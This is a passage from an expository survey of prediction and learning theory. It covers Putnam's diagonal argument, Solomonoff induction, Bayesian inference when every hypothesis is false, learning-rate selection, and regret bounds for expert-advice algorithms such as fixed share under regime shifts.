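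In *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine*, Sterkenburg argues that this comparison is unfair to Carnap. Putnam's method gets its hypotheses from outside, and no program could output a list containing every computable hypothesis. Without such a list, the method fails on some computable patterns, as Carnap's formula does. A Bayesian given such a list would also succeed by assigning each hypothesis on it a positive prior probability. Sterkenburg credits part of this criticism to Kelly, Juhl and Glymour, who asked why Carnap's methods should not have the same outside help.

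Putnam's proposal is useful to a learner facing a shift outside its class because someone can add a hypothesis to the queue after the shift, and the scientist can check it against the whole history. But the guarantee depends entirely on someone proposing the right one.

### Solomonoff's predictor

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed a predictor that, in its simplest version, gives every computable theory a positive weight and averages their predictions, giving more weight to theories that have predicted well. If any computable theory is true, the averaged predictions converge to the true probabilities. Putnam's argument implies that no program can compute this average, because no program can list all the computable theories without also including some that never give an answer.

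Solomonoff and later Leonid Levin worked with a larger class, which includes programs that may stop producing output. A computer can list all the programs in this class. It can also approximate the total probability they give to a history by running more of them for longer, and its estimate never falls. The weighted average of the whole class therefore belongs to the class, which was impossible with the smaller class.

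Sterkenburg explains why this still does not produce a usable universal predictor. To find the probability that the next symbol is a 1, the learner divides the probability of the history followed by a 1 by the probability of the history. Both estimates rise as the computation continues, so their ratio can rise or fall. Suppose a program could approximate the ratio from below. Another program could then write 1s until the estimated probability of a further 1 passed 0.5, write a 0, and start again. Each run of 1s would end, because a universal predictor must eventually give a further 1 a probability above 0.5 if the 1s continue. The resulting sequence would be computable, yet the predictor would give a 1 a probability above 0.5 just before each of infinitely many 0s, so it would not be universal.

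The estimates eventually settle, but the learner cannot know when. If it follows a computable rule for when to stop and predict, it becomes a computable learner, and its predictions will fail on some computable process. Sterkenburg disagrees with researchers who treat Solomonoff's predictor as an ideal for practical methods to approximate. He argues that any computable predictor counts as an approximation under a suitable choice of programming language, so the ideal doesn't rule any of them out. He thinks it is more useful to ask which assumptions a learning method makes and where they hold.

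### Is the refuting process too contrived to matter?

Gilboa and Samuelson admit that it is counterintuitive to imagine the world simulating a learner's reasoning to refute it. Carnap made a similar point about one of Putnam's examples, a pattern in which the prime-numbered positions are red. He replied that "no physicist would seriously consider" such a law. He wanted to consider only laws of finite span, in which the next observation depends on a fixed number of those just before it.

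The objection has some force, but a process can make a learner fail without simulating it. Alternation defeats the learner that predicts the more common symbol, and the growing-gap sequence defeats the one biased toward short blocks. A process that does simulate the learner doesn't have to be complicated either, since its program is only slightly longer than the learner's. *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* concludes that a predictor able to learn every sequence generated by a program of up to n bits must be at least about n bits long. Simple predictors can still learn some very complex sequences. For example, one that always predicts 0 eventually succeeds on any sequence that is all 0s after some point, however complicated its beginning.

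Gilboa and Samuelson's own reply is Proposition 11, which limits how much computing the process can do. Suppose that for each possible process there is a number K such that a program can always work out the next symbol within K steps, however long the history. Then a computable learner can earn 1 on all of these processes without knowing K.

Among the programs that fit the history, the learner uses the one with the lowest sum of complexity and a penalty for computing time. After n periods, the penalty is the total number of steps the program needs for all n predictions, divided by n². A program that never answers has an infinite penalty. One that takes 1,000 steps per prediction has a penalty of about 10 after 100 periods and about 0.1 after 10,000, so in the long run the choice depends only on complexity.

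The learner can find this program in finite time. Some program outputs the history followed by 0s, and its total is finite. Only finitely many programs are simple enough to beat that total, and the learner can stop running each of them once its charge gets too high. The rest of the proof is like that of Proposition 2, since only finitely many false programs can stay ahead of the true one.

A time limit is a natural restriction because it makes the possible processes easy to list. One can pair every program with every time limit and output 0 whenever the program runs over. Belot, in *Mechanical Turkeys*, cites a theorem by Blum and Blum that a class of sequences fits inside a computable list exactly when, in a certain sense, all its members can be computed quickly. Belot also points out that a computable learner can learn to predict some classes that no computable learner can learn to predict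 by working down a list.

Gilboa and Samuelson say that most deterministic models in the social sciences, including regressions, meet their time limit, but some economic time-series models do not. The limit is strict for a bare sequence of 0s and 1s, because a program can read only a fixed number of past symbols in a fixed number of steps. The sequence must therefore eventually repeat. The limit is close to Carnap's finite span, and it excludes the growing-gap sequence, where the program has to compare longer and longer gaps.

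The proof also works when the time per prediction grows in proportion to the length of the history, a case the proposition leaves out. The time penalty then no longer shrinks to zero, but it stays bounded, which is enough. The learner would therefore master the growing-gap sequence. Dividing by a higher power of n would extend the result to slower processes, though by Proposition 10 no such choice can cover every computable process.

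The learner succeeds here because it has more computing power than the process it predicts. *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* notes that the diagonal argument still holds when computing time is limited, because computing a prediction and outputting its opposite takes hardly any longer than making the prediction. A time limit therefore protects a learner from processes slower than itself, but not from one that knows its program and has slightly more computing power.

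## What Bayesian updating does when every hypothesis is false

The learner with a coin-flip safety net can stop using its theories when they do badly, but a Bayesian learner can't. It multiplies each theory's prior probability by the probability that the theory gave to the data, then rescales the results so that they sum to one. These new probabilities are called the posterior. Even if all its theories are false, the learner still divides all of its confidence among them.

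### Convergence on the closest theory

Berk (1966) showed in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* that, under certain conditions, the posterior concentrates on a set called the asymptotic carrier. This set consists of the theories with the smallest KL divergence from the true process, which are also the best under log loss. It contains only the true process if that process is in the class, and one or more false theories otherwise.

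For a finite class and independent observations, this follows from the law of large numbers, which says that the average of many independent draws approaches its expected value. Take two theories, s and t, and let P be the true process. After n observations,

log₂ (posterior odds of s against t) = log₂ (prior odds) + Σ log₂ [s(xᵢ)/t(xᵢ)].

1. The terms in the sum are independent draws of the same quantity, so their average approaches the expected value of log₂ [s(x)/t(x)] under P.
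2. That expected value is D(P‖t) − D(P‖s), because log₂ [s/t] equals log₂ [P/t] − log₂ [P/s].
3. If s is closer to the truth than t, the value is positive. The log odds then grow in proportion to n, and the odds themselves grow exponentially. The prior odds stay fixed, so they matter less and less.
4. The same holds for every theory that is further from the truth than s, so their combined probability tends to zero.

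The last step needs a finite class. With infinitely many theories, each bad one may be unlikely to fit the data well by chance, yet there may always be some bad one that does. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, showed that the posterior can still concentrate near the closest theories in much larger classes. How fast it concentrates depends on how rich the class is and on how much prior probability lies near the closest theories.

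### Two false coins

Suppose a learner gives equal prior probability to two theories about a coin, one that it lands heads with probability 0.3 and the other that it lands heads with probability 0.6. The coin is fair. The KL divergence from the truth is 0.126 bits for the 0.3 theory and 0.029 bits for the 0.6 theory, so the 0.6 theory is the best in the class.

Each head doubles the odds in favour of 0.6, adding 1 bit to the log odds. Each tail multiplies the odds by 4/7, subtracting 0.807 bits. With a fair coin, the average gain is 0.096 bits per toss. After 200 tosses, the expected log odds are 19.3 bits, or about 630,000 to 1 in favour of 0.6, even though that hypothesis is false.

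This figure varies widely by chance. If the number of heads is one standard deviation below or above its mean, the odds are about 90 to 1 or 4.4 billion to 1. There is a 7% chance that the learner will favour 0.3 after 200 tosses, compared with about 1 in 150,000 if the coin's bias were 0.6. A Bayesian learner can therefore take much longer to find the best hypothesis when that hypothesis is false than when it is true.

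Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, describe a more extreme case, in which the coin is fair and the two theories put the probability of heads at 0.2 and 0.8. Both theories are equally far from the truth, and each toss moves the log odds by 2 bits toward one of them. After 1,000 tosses, an excess of 32 heads or 32 tails is typical, which gives odds of 2⁶⁴ to 1 and makes the learner almost certain of one theory. As the tosses continue, the excess changes sign repeatedly, and the learner becomes almost certain of the other theory. Berk also found that the posterior need not converge when the carrier contains several theories.

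A posterior only compares theories with one another, so certainty is not evidence of truth in any of these cases. Odds of 630,000 to 1 mean that 0.6 has predicted far better than 0.3, but it may still have predicted poorly. A coin with bias 0.6 should give about 120 heads in 200 tosses, and the 100 heads that a fair coin typically gives are almost three standard deviations short of that. The posterior can't reflect this shortfall because the learner's only alternative, 0.3, fits the data even worse.

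### What past evidence does after a shift

Suppose that the coin's bias changes to 0.2 after the first 200 tosses. The closest theory is now 0.3, and each toss moves the log odds towards it by 0.446 bits on average. The learner has 19.3 bits of old evidence to offset, which takes about 43 tosses. If the first regime had lasted 2,000 tosses, the learner would have 193 bits to offset, which would take about 430 tosses. Until then it considers heads more likely, and if it bets on heads it is right only 20% of the time.

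The learner becomes nearly certain that the coin's probability of heads is 0.3, when it is actually 0.2. This error doesn't change which side to bet on in a single toss, because both values favour tails. But under log loss, the learner keeps losing an average of 0.037 bits more per toss than it would if it used the true probability.

Better theories would not have shortened the delay. If the bias had been exactly 0.6 for 200 tosses and then exactly 0.3, the reversal would have taken about 209 tosses, because the 0.6 theory would have built up a larger lead. The delay arises because the bias never changes under either theory, so the learner gives the first toss as much weight as the latest. Methods that give old evidence less weight adapt faster.

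### A regression that misleads the posterior

Berk's theorem suggests that, given plenty of data, a Bayesian whose hypotheses are all false will still find the best of them. Grünwald and van Ommen tested this on linear regression and found that the Bayesian can fail to do so for a long time.

Their learner predicts a number Y from a set of 50 inputs. It has a separate model for each number of inputs it might use, from 0 to 50, and a prior over the models and their coefficients. Every model assumes that the noise in Y has the same variance everywhere. In the misspecified experiment, half of the observations, chosen at random, have all inputs and Y equal to zero. In the other half, the inputs are independent standard normal numbers, and Y is 0.1 times the sum of the first four, plus noise with variance 1/20. The noise variance is zero at some points and 1/20 at others, which no theory in the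 class allows. The class still contains the correct coefficients. Its best theory uses only the first four inputs, gives each a coefficient of 0.1, and sets the noise variance to the average, 1/40. This theory has the smallest KL divergence from the truth and the smallest squared error.

Over 30 runs, the Bayesian learner favoured models with far too many inputs. Until about 100 observations, its squared error was roughly three times that of the best theory, and it underestimated its own error. The same method did very well in Grünwald and van Ommen's control with constant noise. It also did well without the observations at zero, which seem harmless because they lie exactly on the correct line.

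The learner eventually recovered. With 100 inputs instead of 50, it took longer to recover in the misspecified experiment, while the control hardly changed. Grünwald and van Ommen infer that with infinitely many inputs it would never recover, though they did not prove this for regression. Grünwald and Langford had earlier proved a similar failure for a more artificial classification problem.

### How a mixture beats every theory in it

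A Bayesian learner's averaged prediction can differ from that of every theory it considers. In the two-coin example, a learner that gives 0.3 a weight of 1/3 and 0.6 a weight of 2/3 predicts heads with probability 0.5, which is correct even though both theories are false. Its log loss is 1 bit per toss, compared with 1.029 bits for the better theory. With only two coins this advantage is brief, because the weights soon move towards 0.6.

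In the regression the advantage lasted much longer. Models with many inputs fit the noisy observations closely and so underestimate the noise. At points where the inputs aren't zero, uncertainty about the coefficients makes the averaged prediction more spread out. Where the inputs are all zero, that uncertainty has no effect, and the learner gives a very narrow prediction that happens to be right. This lowers its log loss by more than its bad predictions elsewhere raise it, though the wrong regression line still increases its squared error. Grünwald and van Ommen call this hypercompression, since a lower log loss corresponds to a shorter encoding of the data.

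A Bayesian who believed the prior would consider hypercompression almost impossible. If a theory is true, the ratio of the mixture's probability for the data to the theory's own has an expected value of at most 1, so the chance that this ratio reaches e^K is at most e^−K. After about 90 observations, the mixture's probability for the data was more than e^30 times the best theory's. If that theory were true, the chance of this would be at most e^−30, or about 1 in 10 trillion. This shows that something is wrong with the model or the prior, even though the learner's log loss is excellent. Grünwald and van Ommen agree that ordinary updating is fine if log loss is all that matters.

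### Turning down the learning rate

Their repair is to raise the likelihood to a power η, called the learning rate:

posterior(t) ∝ prior(t) × [probability that t gave to the data]^η.

Ordinary updating has η = 1, and a learner with η = 0 never updates its prior. Statisticians call the method generalized Bayes and also use it with losses other than log loss. In the regression with a fixed set of inputs, lowering η has the same effect on the estimated coefficients as penalizing large ones more strongly, so the learner is less able to fit noise.

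Grünwald and van Ommen choose η with an algorithm called SafeBayes. For each candidate rate, it goes through the data in order and computes the posterior before each observation. It then calculates the expected log loss of a single theory drawn at random from that posterior, instead of the loss of the average prediction. SafeBayes chooses the rate with the lowest total loss. Scoring single theories removes the reward for hypercompression. In the coin example, a learner that drew 0.3 a third of the time and 0.6 otherwise would lose 1.062 bits per toss, which is worse than always using 0.6. Choosing η by the loss of the average prediction, as a Bayesian naturally would, gave values close to 1 and did not help.

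In the misspecified regression, SafeBayes usually chose a learning rate of about 0.4 and made far smaller errors than ordinary Bayesian updating. It needed about twice as many observations as in the control to reach a given accuracy, which is reasonable when half the observations carry little information. In the control, it did only slightly worse than ordinary Bayesian updating. It is unclear how often real data cause this kind of failure. Grünwald and van Ommen call their example "evilly chosen", but a weaker form of the problem remained when the easy points were close to zero rather than exactly zero.

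A lower learning rate does not make the learner adapt faster to a shift. With η = 0.5, the odds after 200 tosses of the fair coin are about 800 to 1 instead of 630,000 to 1. But the learner also counts each toss of the new regime at half strength, so the reversal still takes 43 tosses.

### Nobody agrees on how to choose the rate

The right learning rate depends on what the learner wants and on the true process, which the learner doesn't know. Suppose the model is a normal distribution with an unknown mean and a standard deviation of 1, but the data have a standard deviation of 2. The posterior for the mean is centred in the right place but half as wide as it should be, and its 95% intervals contain the true mean only about 67% of the time. Setting η to 1/4 doubles the width and fixes the problem exactly, but only someone who knew the true standard deviation could calculate that value.

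Wu and Martin (2020), in *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference*, compared four ways of estimating η from data, including SafeBayes. They tested each method on a regression whose noise depended strongly on one input, with 400 observations, and measured how often regions meant to contain the true coefficients 95% of the time actually contained them. The rate was 95% for one method, 84% for SafeBayes, and 81% and 69% for the other two. Martin co-invented the method that reached 95%, which adjusts η until the regions have the right coverage on resampled data. The comparison also somewhat disadvantages SafeBayes, which aims at good prediction rather than coverage.

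All four methods did badly in a second test. Wu and Martin used a logistic model with the wrong shape to estimate how much a patient's measurements must improve before the patient feels better. With 100 observations and the most severe misspecification, the 95% intervals contained the true value about 73–75% of the time. With 400 observations, this fell to 23–29%, because the estimates were centred on the wrong value and more data made the intervals narrower. A learning rate mainly changes how spread out a posterior is, so it can't correct this error.

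The learning rate may not matter much for prediction either. McLatchie, Fong and colleagues (2024) proved in *Predictive performance of power posteriors* that once the posterior has concentrated, all learning rates within a fixed positive range give almost the same predictions. Searching for the rate that predicts best is then ill-defined, because so many rates are nearly tied. So the rate matters mostly in small samples or in models whose posterior concentrates slowly. This is consistent with the regression experiments, where the damage occurred before the posterior had concentrated.

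Newer proposals have not settled how to choose the learning rate. *Learning rate selection via weighted Fisher divergence* (2026) adds another rule to the many already proposed. *When can a posterior predictive check identify the learning rate?* (2026) examines a rule that compares the real data with data simulated from the fitted model. In a standard regression with known noise variance, the result of the check is the same for every rate. With unknown variance and a common default prior, the result doesn't depend on the data, so the rule in effect fixes the rate before any data are collected.

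### A small regret and a large gap

Under log loss, the cost of not knowing which theory is best turns out to be small, even when all of them are false. Vituri and Feder study a learner with a class Θ when the true process can be anything in a larger set Φ. The minimax regret is the smallest expected regret against the best theory in Θ that the learner can guarantee, whichever process in Φ is true. They show that it equals the maximum, over all prior distributions on Φ, of

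(information the data carry about which process is true) − (average KL divergence of the true process from Θ).

A larger Φ gives the learner more to find out, which raises the first term. But the best theory in Θ predicts badly when the true process is far from Θ, and this raises the second term, which is subtracted. The learner therefore finds it hardest to match the best theory in Θ when the true process is in Θ or very close to it. Vituri and Feder prove that the minimax regret is at least the realizable regret for Θ and at most the realizable regret for a slightly enlarged Θ, plus a vanishing term.

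In the main example, the learner's class Θ contains every coin with a bias between 0.25 and 0.75, and the true bias can be anything from 0 to 1. When the learner predicts the thousandth toss from the first 999, its minimax regret is 0.000708 bits, compared with 0.000707 if the true bias is sure to be in Θ. Both figures are for a learner that can use predictions from outside Θ. If it can only average the predictions of coins in Θ, misspecification adds about 0.3 bits to its total regret, however many tosses it predicts.

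The approximation gap is a separate loss. If the true bias is 0.9, the best theory in the class is 0.75, which loses 0.105 more bits per toss than the true bias would. The regrets below follow from Vituri and Feder's large-sample formulas.

| Total cost in bits | 1,000 tosses | 10,000 tosses |
|---|---|---|
| Minimax regret, true bias in the class | 3.0 | 4.7 |
| Minimax regret, any true bias, learner averages its own theories | 3.3 | 5.0 |
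| Approximation gap, true bias 0.9 | 105 | 1,045 |

The regret grows with the logarithm of the number of tosses, so the regret per toss falls towards zero. The gap per toss stays the same, and only a new theory can reduce it.

A learner can have small regret even when the best theory in its class is useless. Suppose the class contains coins of every possible bias, and the sequence alternates between two symbols. Over 1,000 symbols, a learner that averages all the biases, with the weights Vituri and Feder recommend, loses about 5.3 bits more than the best coin. But the best coin is the fair one, which loses 1,000 bits on a sequence that could be predicted perfectly by a theory that the symbols alternate.

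The enlarged version of Θ can be much harder to learn than Θ. In one example, where each observation has infinitely many components, the lower bound grows like log n and the upper bound like (log n)², so the theorem no longer shows that misspecification adds little regret. The regression experiments also show that a small regret in log loss can come with a large squared error.

The comparison with the realizable case also assumes that the true process produces independent observations from one fixed distribution, which excludes a regime shift. Some guarantees hold without that assumption, but they don't ensure good predictions after a shift. The learner with coins 0.3 and 0.6 never falls more than 1 bit behind the better coin on any sequence, because its averaged probability for the data is always at least half of what either coin gave. This is true even during the 430 tosses it takes to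 abandon 0.6 after a long first regime. During those tosses, 0.6 still fits the whole history better than 0.3, so the learner has almost no regret while it predicts the new regime badly.

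## Doing nearly as well as the best theory, or the best sequence of theories

The learner with a coin-flip safety net discards a theory at its first error. A learner that keeps theories after they make errors can do much better. Researchers in online learning study how close such a learner can come to the best theory in its class, without assuming anything about where the data come from.

*How to Use Expert Advice* (Cesa-Bianchi, Freund and colleagues, 1997) explains why a learner can do nearly as well as its best theory even though no learner can guarantee a payoff above 1/2. On most sequences, neither the learner nor any of its theories predicts much better than chance, so the learner loses little by comparison. The hard sequences have a pattern that one theory predicts well, and the learner has to find that theory quickly.

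### Exponential weights

Suppose the learner has N theories, which this literature calls experts. In each of T rounds, every theory has a loss between 0 and 1, such as 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one. The exponential weights algorithm works as follows:

1. Give every theory a weight of 1/N.
2. In each round, draw a theory at random, with probabilities equal to the weights, and follow its prediction.
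3. After the outcome, multiply each theory's weight by e^(−η × its loss), where η is a positive number.
4. Rescale the weights so that they sum to one, and go back to step 2.

This is the generalized Bayes update with prediction errors in place of log loss, and η is again the learning rate. Here, though, a short derivation shows how to choose η. Let pᵢ be the weight of theory i at the start of a round and ℓᵢ its loss in that round. The learner's expected loss is the weighted average Σ pᵢℓᵢ.

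1. By Hoeffding's inequality, Σ pᵢℓᵢ ≤ −(1/η) ln(Σ pᵢe^(−ηℓᵢ)) + η/8. The last term is small because losses between 0 and 1 can't vary much.
2. Without rescaling, the total weight would start at 1 and shrink by the factor Σ pᵢe^(−ηℓᵢ) in each round. Adding up the rounds, the learner's total loss is at most −(1/η) ln W + ηT/8, where W is the total weight left at the end.
3. W is at least the weight left on the best theory, which is e^(−ηL)/N if that theory's total loss is L. So −(1/η) ln W is at most L + (ln N)/η.
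4. The regret is therefore at most (ln N)/η + ηT/8. This is smallest when η = √(8 ln N/T), which gives √(T ln N/2).

The bound doesn't assume that a true process generates the data, so it holds for every sequence, as long as the data don't depend on random draws the learner has yet to make. With 10 theories and 10,000 rounds, it allows about 107 more errors than the best theory makes. If the best theory errs 40% of the time, the learner errs at most about 41% of the time on average.

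The learner can also use the 14 repeating blocks of up to three symbols to predict the growing-gap sequence. Over the first 218 symbols, "always 0" makes 24 errors and the bound adds 17, so the learner's expected number of errors is at most 41. The learner that ranked blocks by length and discarded the refuted ones made 172 errors after the shift, not counting any before it.

*How to Use Expert Advice* also shows that for large N and T, no algorithm can improve on the constant in √(T ln N/2). The learner can do better if it knows that some theory will be very good. For example, if it knows the best of 10 theories will make 100 errors, it can keep its regret below 17. If it doesn't know T, it can lower η as the rounds pass. *Efficient Tracking of Large Classes of Experts* (György, Linder and Lugosi, 2011) gives a bound of √(T ln N) for this case, or about 152 errors in the example.

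The regret also depends on the type of loss. Under log loss, a learner that averages its theories' probabilities avoids the η/8 term, and its regret is at most ln N, or 3.3 bits for 10 theories, however long the data run. But if losses are occasionally enormous, as in a financial crash, the regret can grow faster than √T. *Prediction with Expert Advice under Heavy-Tailed Losses* (Shibukawa and Ito, 2026) shows that when the only known limit is on the average of the losses raised to the power 1.5, the best possible rate in T is T^(2/3).

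### When the best theory changes

Suppose the data are 5,000 1s followed by 5,000 0s, and the learner's theories are "always 1" and "always 0". Each theory makes 5,000 errors in total. Exponential weights, like ordinary Bayesian updating, count old evidence in full, so "always 0" needs 5,000 rounds after the shift to match the error count of "always 1". The learner also makes about 5,000 errors, nearly all after the shift, so its regret relative to either theory is almost zero.

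The bound holds, but it compares the learner with the best single theory, which is a useless comparator here. A better one is a sequence of theories, such as "always 1" for 5,000 rounds and then "always 0", which makes no errors here. György and colleagues call such a sequence a meta expert. The learner can treat each sequence as one more theory and run exponential weights over all of them.

With 10 theories and 10,000 rounds, the number of sequences that switch at most five times is

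Σ C(9,999, j) × 10 × 9ʲ, for j from 0 to 5,

where C(9,999, j) counts the ways to place j switches. The total is about 5 × 10²³, but its natural logarithm is only 54.6. The bound is √(10,000 × 54.6/2), or about 520 extra errors, compared with 107 for a single theory. If the best sequence errs 10% of the time, the learner errs about 15% of the time. The difficulty is that no computer can update 5 × 10²³ weights in every round.

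### Fixed share

Herbster and Warmuth (1998), in *Tracking the Best Expert*, found a method that needs only one weight per theory. Their fixed-share algorithm adds one step to exponential weights. After each round's update, every theory gives up a small fraction α of its weight, and the algorithm divides the total equally among all N theories:

new weight = (1 − α) × updated weight + α/N.

No weight can then fall below α/N, so a theory that did badly in one regime can regain weight quickly in the next. On the sequence of 5,000 1s followed by 5,000 0s, with α and η chosen for one switch, the weight of "always 0" reaches one half about 71 rounds after the shift instead of 5,000. The learner makes about 85 errors in total.

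This small change in effect weights every sequence. *Score-based change point detection via tracking the best of infinitely many experts* (2024) describes fixed share as exponential weighting over all sequences with a special prior. The prior generates a sequence by picking a theory at random, then in each round keeping it with probability 1 − α and otherwise picking again from all N. Two sequences that use the same theory in the current round are equally likely to continue in any given way, whatever theories they used earlier. The learner can therefore pool their weights and needs to store only ten numbers.

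Hamilton's regime-switching model uses the same steps, with likelihoods in place of e^(−η × loss). But it assumes that regimes actually switch at random, and the fixed-share guarantee holds without that assumption.

The guarantee follows from the prior. In general, a comparator with prior weight w adds ln(1/w) where a class of N equally weighted theories adds ln N. The best α for five switches in 10,000 rounds is about 0.0005, and ln(1/w) for a sequence with five switches is then 56.8. A theorem in *Mirror Descent Meets Fixed Share (and feels no regret)* (Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and colleagues, 2012) gives a bound of about 533 extra errors, only 11 more than exponential weights over the full list. The guarantee weakens as the comparator switches more often:

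| Switches in 10,000 rounds | Extra errors, at most |
|---|---|
| 0 | 107 |
| 5 | 533 |
| 50 | 1,470 |
| 500 | 3,960 |
| 1,000 | 5,270 |

At 1,000 switches, or one every ten rounds, the guarantee is useless for predicting 0s and 1s, because random guessing would produce only about 5,000 errors.

Of the 56.8 in the five-switch example, 43.0 comes from not knowing when the switches occur and only 13.8 from not knowing which theories to use. This limits the value of guessing which theory will be best next. In *Policy-Controlled Generalized Share*, Hu (2026) trains a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, to choose η, α and the theories that receive the shared weight. The regret bound holds for any such controller, and a switch adds less to the bound if the controller has been sending more weight to the theory that becomes best. If half of the shared weight always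 went to that theory, the bound in the example would fall from 533 to 494, and the reduction would be larger with more theories. In Hu's experiments, the method had the lowest average regret on all seven kinds of artificial changing data, and its advantage grew with the number of theories.

### Regimes that return

Calm and crisis may alternate many times, with one theory best in every calm period and another best in every crisis. Fixed share doesn't exploit this repetition, because it shares weight equally among theories whether or not they have worked before. *Tracking a Small Set of Experts by Mixing Past Posteriors* (Bousquet and Warmuth, 2002) instead shares weight according to the weights the theories held in the past. A theory that did best in an earlier regime had a large weight then, so it now gets a large share.

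With a million theories, each switch adds ln 1,000,000, or 13.8, to the logarithm in fixed share's bound, in addition to the term for the timing of the switches. If the best theory always comes from the same three, the redirected version adds about 40 once, to identify the three, and then about 1.1 per switch. However, its bound counts the timing term twice.

Assos, Brahmbhatt and Hazan (2026), in *Tracking a Small Set of Experts in Online Convex Optimization*, ask whether this works when theories form a continuum, such as regressions with d coefficients. For a family of losses that includes squared error, a learner with unlimited computing power can keep its regret to roughly d + k when a few theories alternate over k switches. The best known fast algorithms incur regret of roughly dk because they relearn all d coefficients after each switch. Assos and colleagues show that, if a standard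 computational hardness conjecture holds, no fast algorithm can guarantee much less than k√d, even when only two theories alternate. A learner may therefore have enough data to recognise an old regime but be unable to do so in a reasonable time.

### Regret over every interval and against a moving target

A learner can have low regret over the whole history but high regret over part of it. Adaptive regret, also called interval regret, is the learner's largest regret over any interval, measured against the best single theory for that interval. In the example with 5,000 1s and 5,000 0s, exponential weights have almost no regret overall but an adaptive regret of nearly 5,000.

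Fixed share does much better. If the learner sets α and η for intervals of up to τ rounds, its regret on each of them is at most √(τ ln(eNτ)/2). With 10 theories and τ = 1,000, it makes at most about 71 more errors in any 1,000 rounds than the theory that was best for those rounds. Other algorithms have regret that grows at a rate of about √τ on intervals of every length τ at once. For losses such as squared error, Assos and colleagues use an older method, Follow-the-Leading-History. It starts copies of a learner at different times and combines their predictions with exponential weights. After a shift, the copies that started recently carry little evidence from before it.

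Dynamic regret compares the learner with a comparator that can move in every round, which suits problems where the rule drifts. Suppose the best value of a regression coefficient rises steadily from 0 to 1 over 10,000 rounds. It changes in every round, so counting switches gives no useful bound. But the path length P, the total distance the comparator moves, is only 1. The best possible rate for general convex losses over T rounds is about √(T(1 + P)), so slow drift raises the rate only slightly. *Revisiting Smoothed Online Learning* (2026) traces path length to Martin Zinkevich's work in 2003, which gave the weaker rate (1 + P)√T. If P is 100 and T is 10,000, ignoring constants, the older rate is about 10,000 and the newer one about 1,000.

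A learner that does well on every interval also keeps up with a moving comparator when the list of theories is finite, but not in general. Wang, Zhao and Zhou (2026) show this in *On the Relation Between Interval Regret and Dynamic Regret*, contrary to what a standard textbook suggests. They construct cases where a learner has the best possible interval regret but, with a path length of 1, a dynamic regret of order T^(3/5) instead of √T. Over a million rounds, that is about four times as much, ignoring constants. The interval guarantee is weak here because no fixed theory stays close to a moving one over a long interval, and the small regrets add up over many short intervals. They remedy this by running the interval method over a larger set of theories with modified losses.

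Averaging over a recent window can mislead even more. Suppose a target alternates between 0 and 1 and the loss is the squared error. Predicting 0.5 minimises the average loss over any window of even length, so by that measure the learner cannot improve. But its loss is 0.25 in every round, while a comparator that alternates with the target has zero loss. *A Stationarity-Based Regret Framework for Time-Varying Nonconvex Composite Optimization* (2026) notes more generally that regret can be low by such a measure while dynamic regret grows in proportion to T.

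### Why constant change defeats every learner

Regret is sublinear if it grows more slowly than the number of rounds T, so that the extra loss per round tends to zero. No learner can guarantee this against a comparator that can change without limit. If each symbol is a fair coin flip, any learner is wrong half the time on average. A comparator chosen in hindsight that switches freely between "always 0" and "always 1" makes no errors, so the learner's expected regret is T/2.

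Limiting how often the comparator switches reduces its advantage but doesn't remove it. In a block of 100 flips, the more common symbol appears about 54 times on average, so a comparator that can switch every 100 rounds beats any learner by about 400 errors in 10,000 rounds. If it can switch every ten rounds, the margin is about 1,230. At either frequency, doubling the number of rounds doubles the regret. Regret can be sublinear only if switches become rarer over time or, when the comparator changes gradually, if the distance it moves per round shrinks towards zero.

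The comparator's advantage in this example is pure luck, so failing to match it isn't a fault in the learner. But a worst-case guarantee must also cover real, rapid regime shifts, which the learner can't distinguish from luck over a short stretch.

### Assuming that regimes switch in a known way

Some of this pessimism goes away if the shifts have a structure. Poudel (2026), in *Regime-Arrival Uncertainty in Generalization Bounds under Distribution Shift*, studies a world that alternates at random between a calm regime and a crisis regime. For any fixed predictor,

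future error − training error = (future crisis share − training crisis share) × (crisis error − calm error).

Suppose a model errs 5% of the time in calm periods and 30% in crises, and that crises made up 10% of its training data. Its training error is 7.5%. If crises make up 40% of the future, its error doubles to 15%. The overall error of a model with the same error rate in both regimes would not depend on how often crises occurred.

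Poudel tested the approach on 25 years of global share indices. An estimate based on this formula and the actual share of crises in the later period tracked the increase in error fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.73. An estimate from the training data alone, which showed what crises look like but not when the next one would come, had no significant correlation with the increase.

Long regimes also reduce the amount of information in a data set. If a calm market has a 1% chance per day of entering a crisis, and a crisis has a 5% chance per day of ending, Poudel's formula guarantees the equivalent of only about 30 independent observations from 6,300 trading days. A predictor trained only in calm periods isn't guaranteed to do well in a crisis, because two markets that behave identically in calm periods can behave differently in crises. The formula also assumes that future crises resemble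 past ones, and in a new kind of crisis the predictor's error would change.

### Low regret to bad theories

Regret bounds still hold after a shift outside the class, but they only guarantee that the learner will do nearly as well as the best of its theories. Low regret is of little use when every theory is bad, as when a learner whose only theories are coins faces an alternating sequence. Fixed share doesn't help there, because any sequence of coins that rarely switches is also wrong about half the time.

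The usual reply is to add more theories, since the bound depends on their number only through its logarithm. Going from 10 theories to a million raises the bound from 107 to 263 errors in 10,000 rounds. The addition improves the guarantee on total errors if at least one new theory makes at least 157 fewer errors than the best old one. The class can even be infinite, provided the learner gives each theory a positive prior weight.

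This reply is strong when regimes are long and the learner has some idea of what might happen, but weaker when regimes are short. In a regime of 50 rounds, the bound allows about 8 extra errors with 10 theories and 19 with a million, which is more than a third of the rounds. The learner also can't include a theory for every possible sequence. There are 2ᵀ sequences of T binary symbols, so the bound would be 0.59T extra errors, more than the 0.5T errors expected from guessing by coin flip. Someone therefore still has to decide which theories to include. Although the bound grows at most logarithmically with the number of theories, running a million of them still takes a lot of computation.

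The logarithmic bound on extra loss also assumes that the learner sees how every theory would have done. A doctor who prescribes one drug, for example, doesn't see what the others would have achieved. Zhu (2023), in *Interactive Machine Learning*, shows that in such problems, a learner that doesn't know how rich a class it needs can't always keep its extra loss logarithmic as it adapts. The extra loss can be polynomial, growing as a power of the problem's size.

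### When actions change the data

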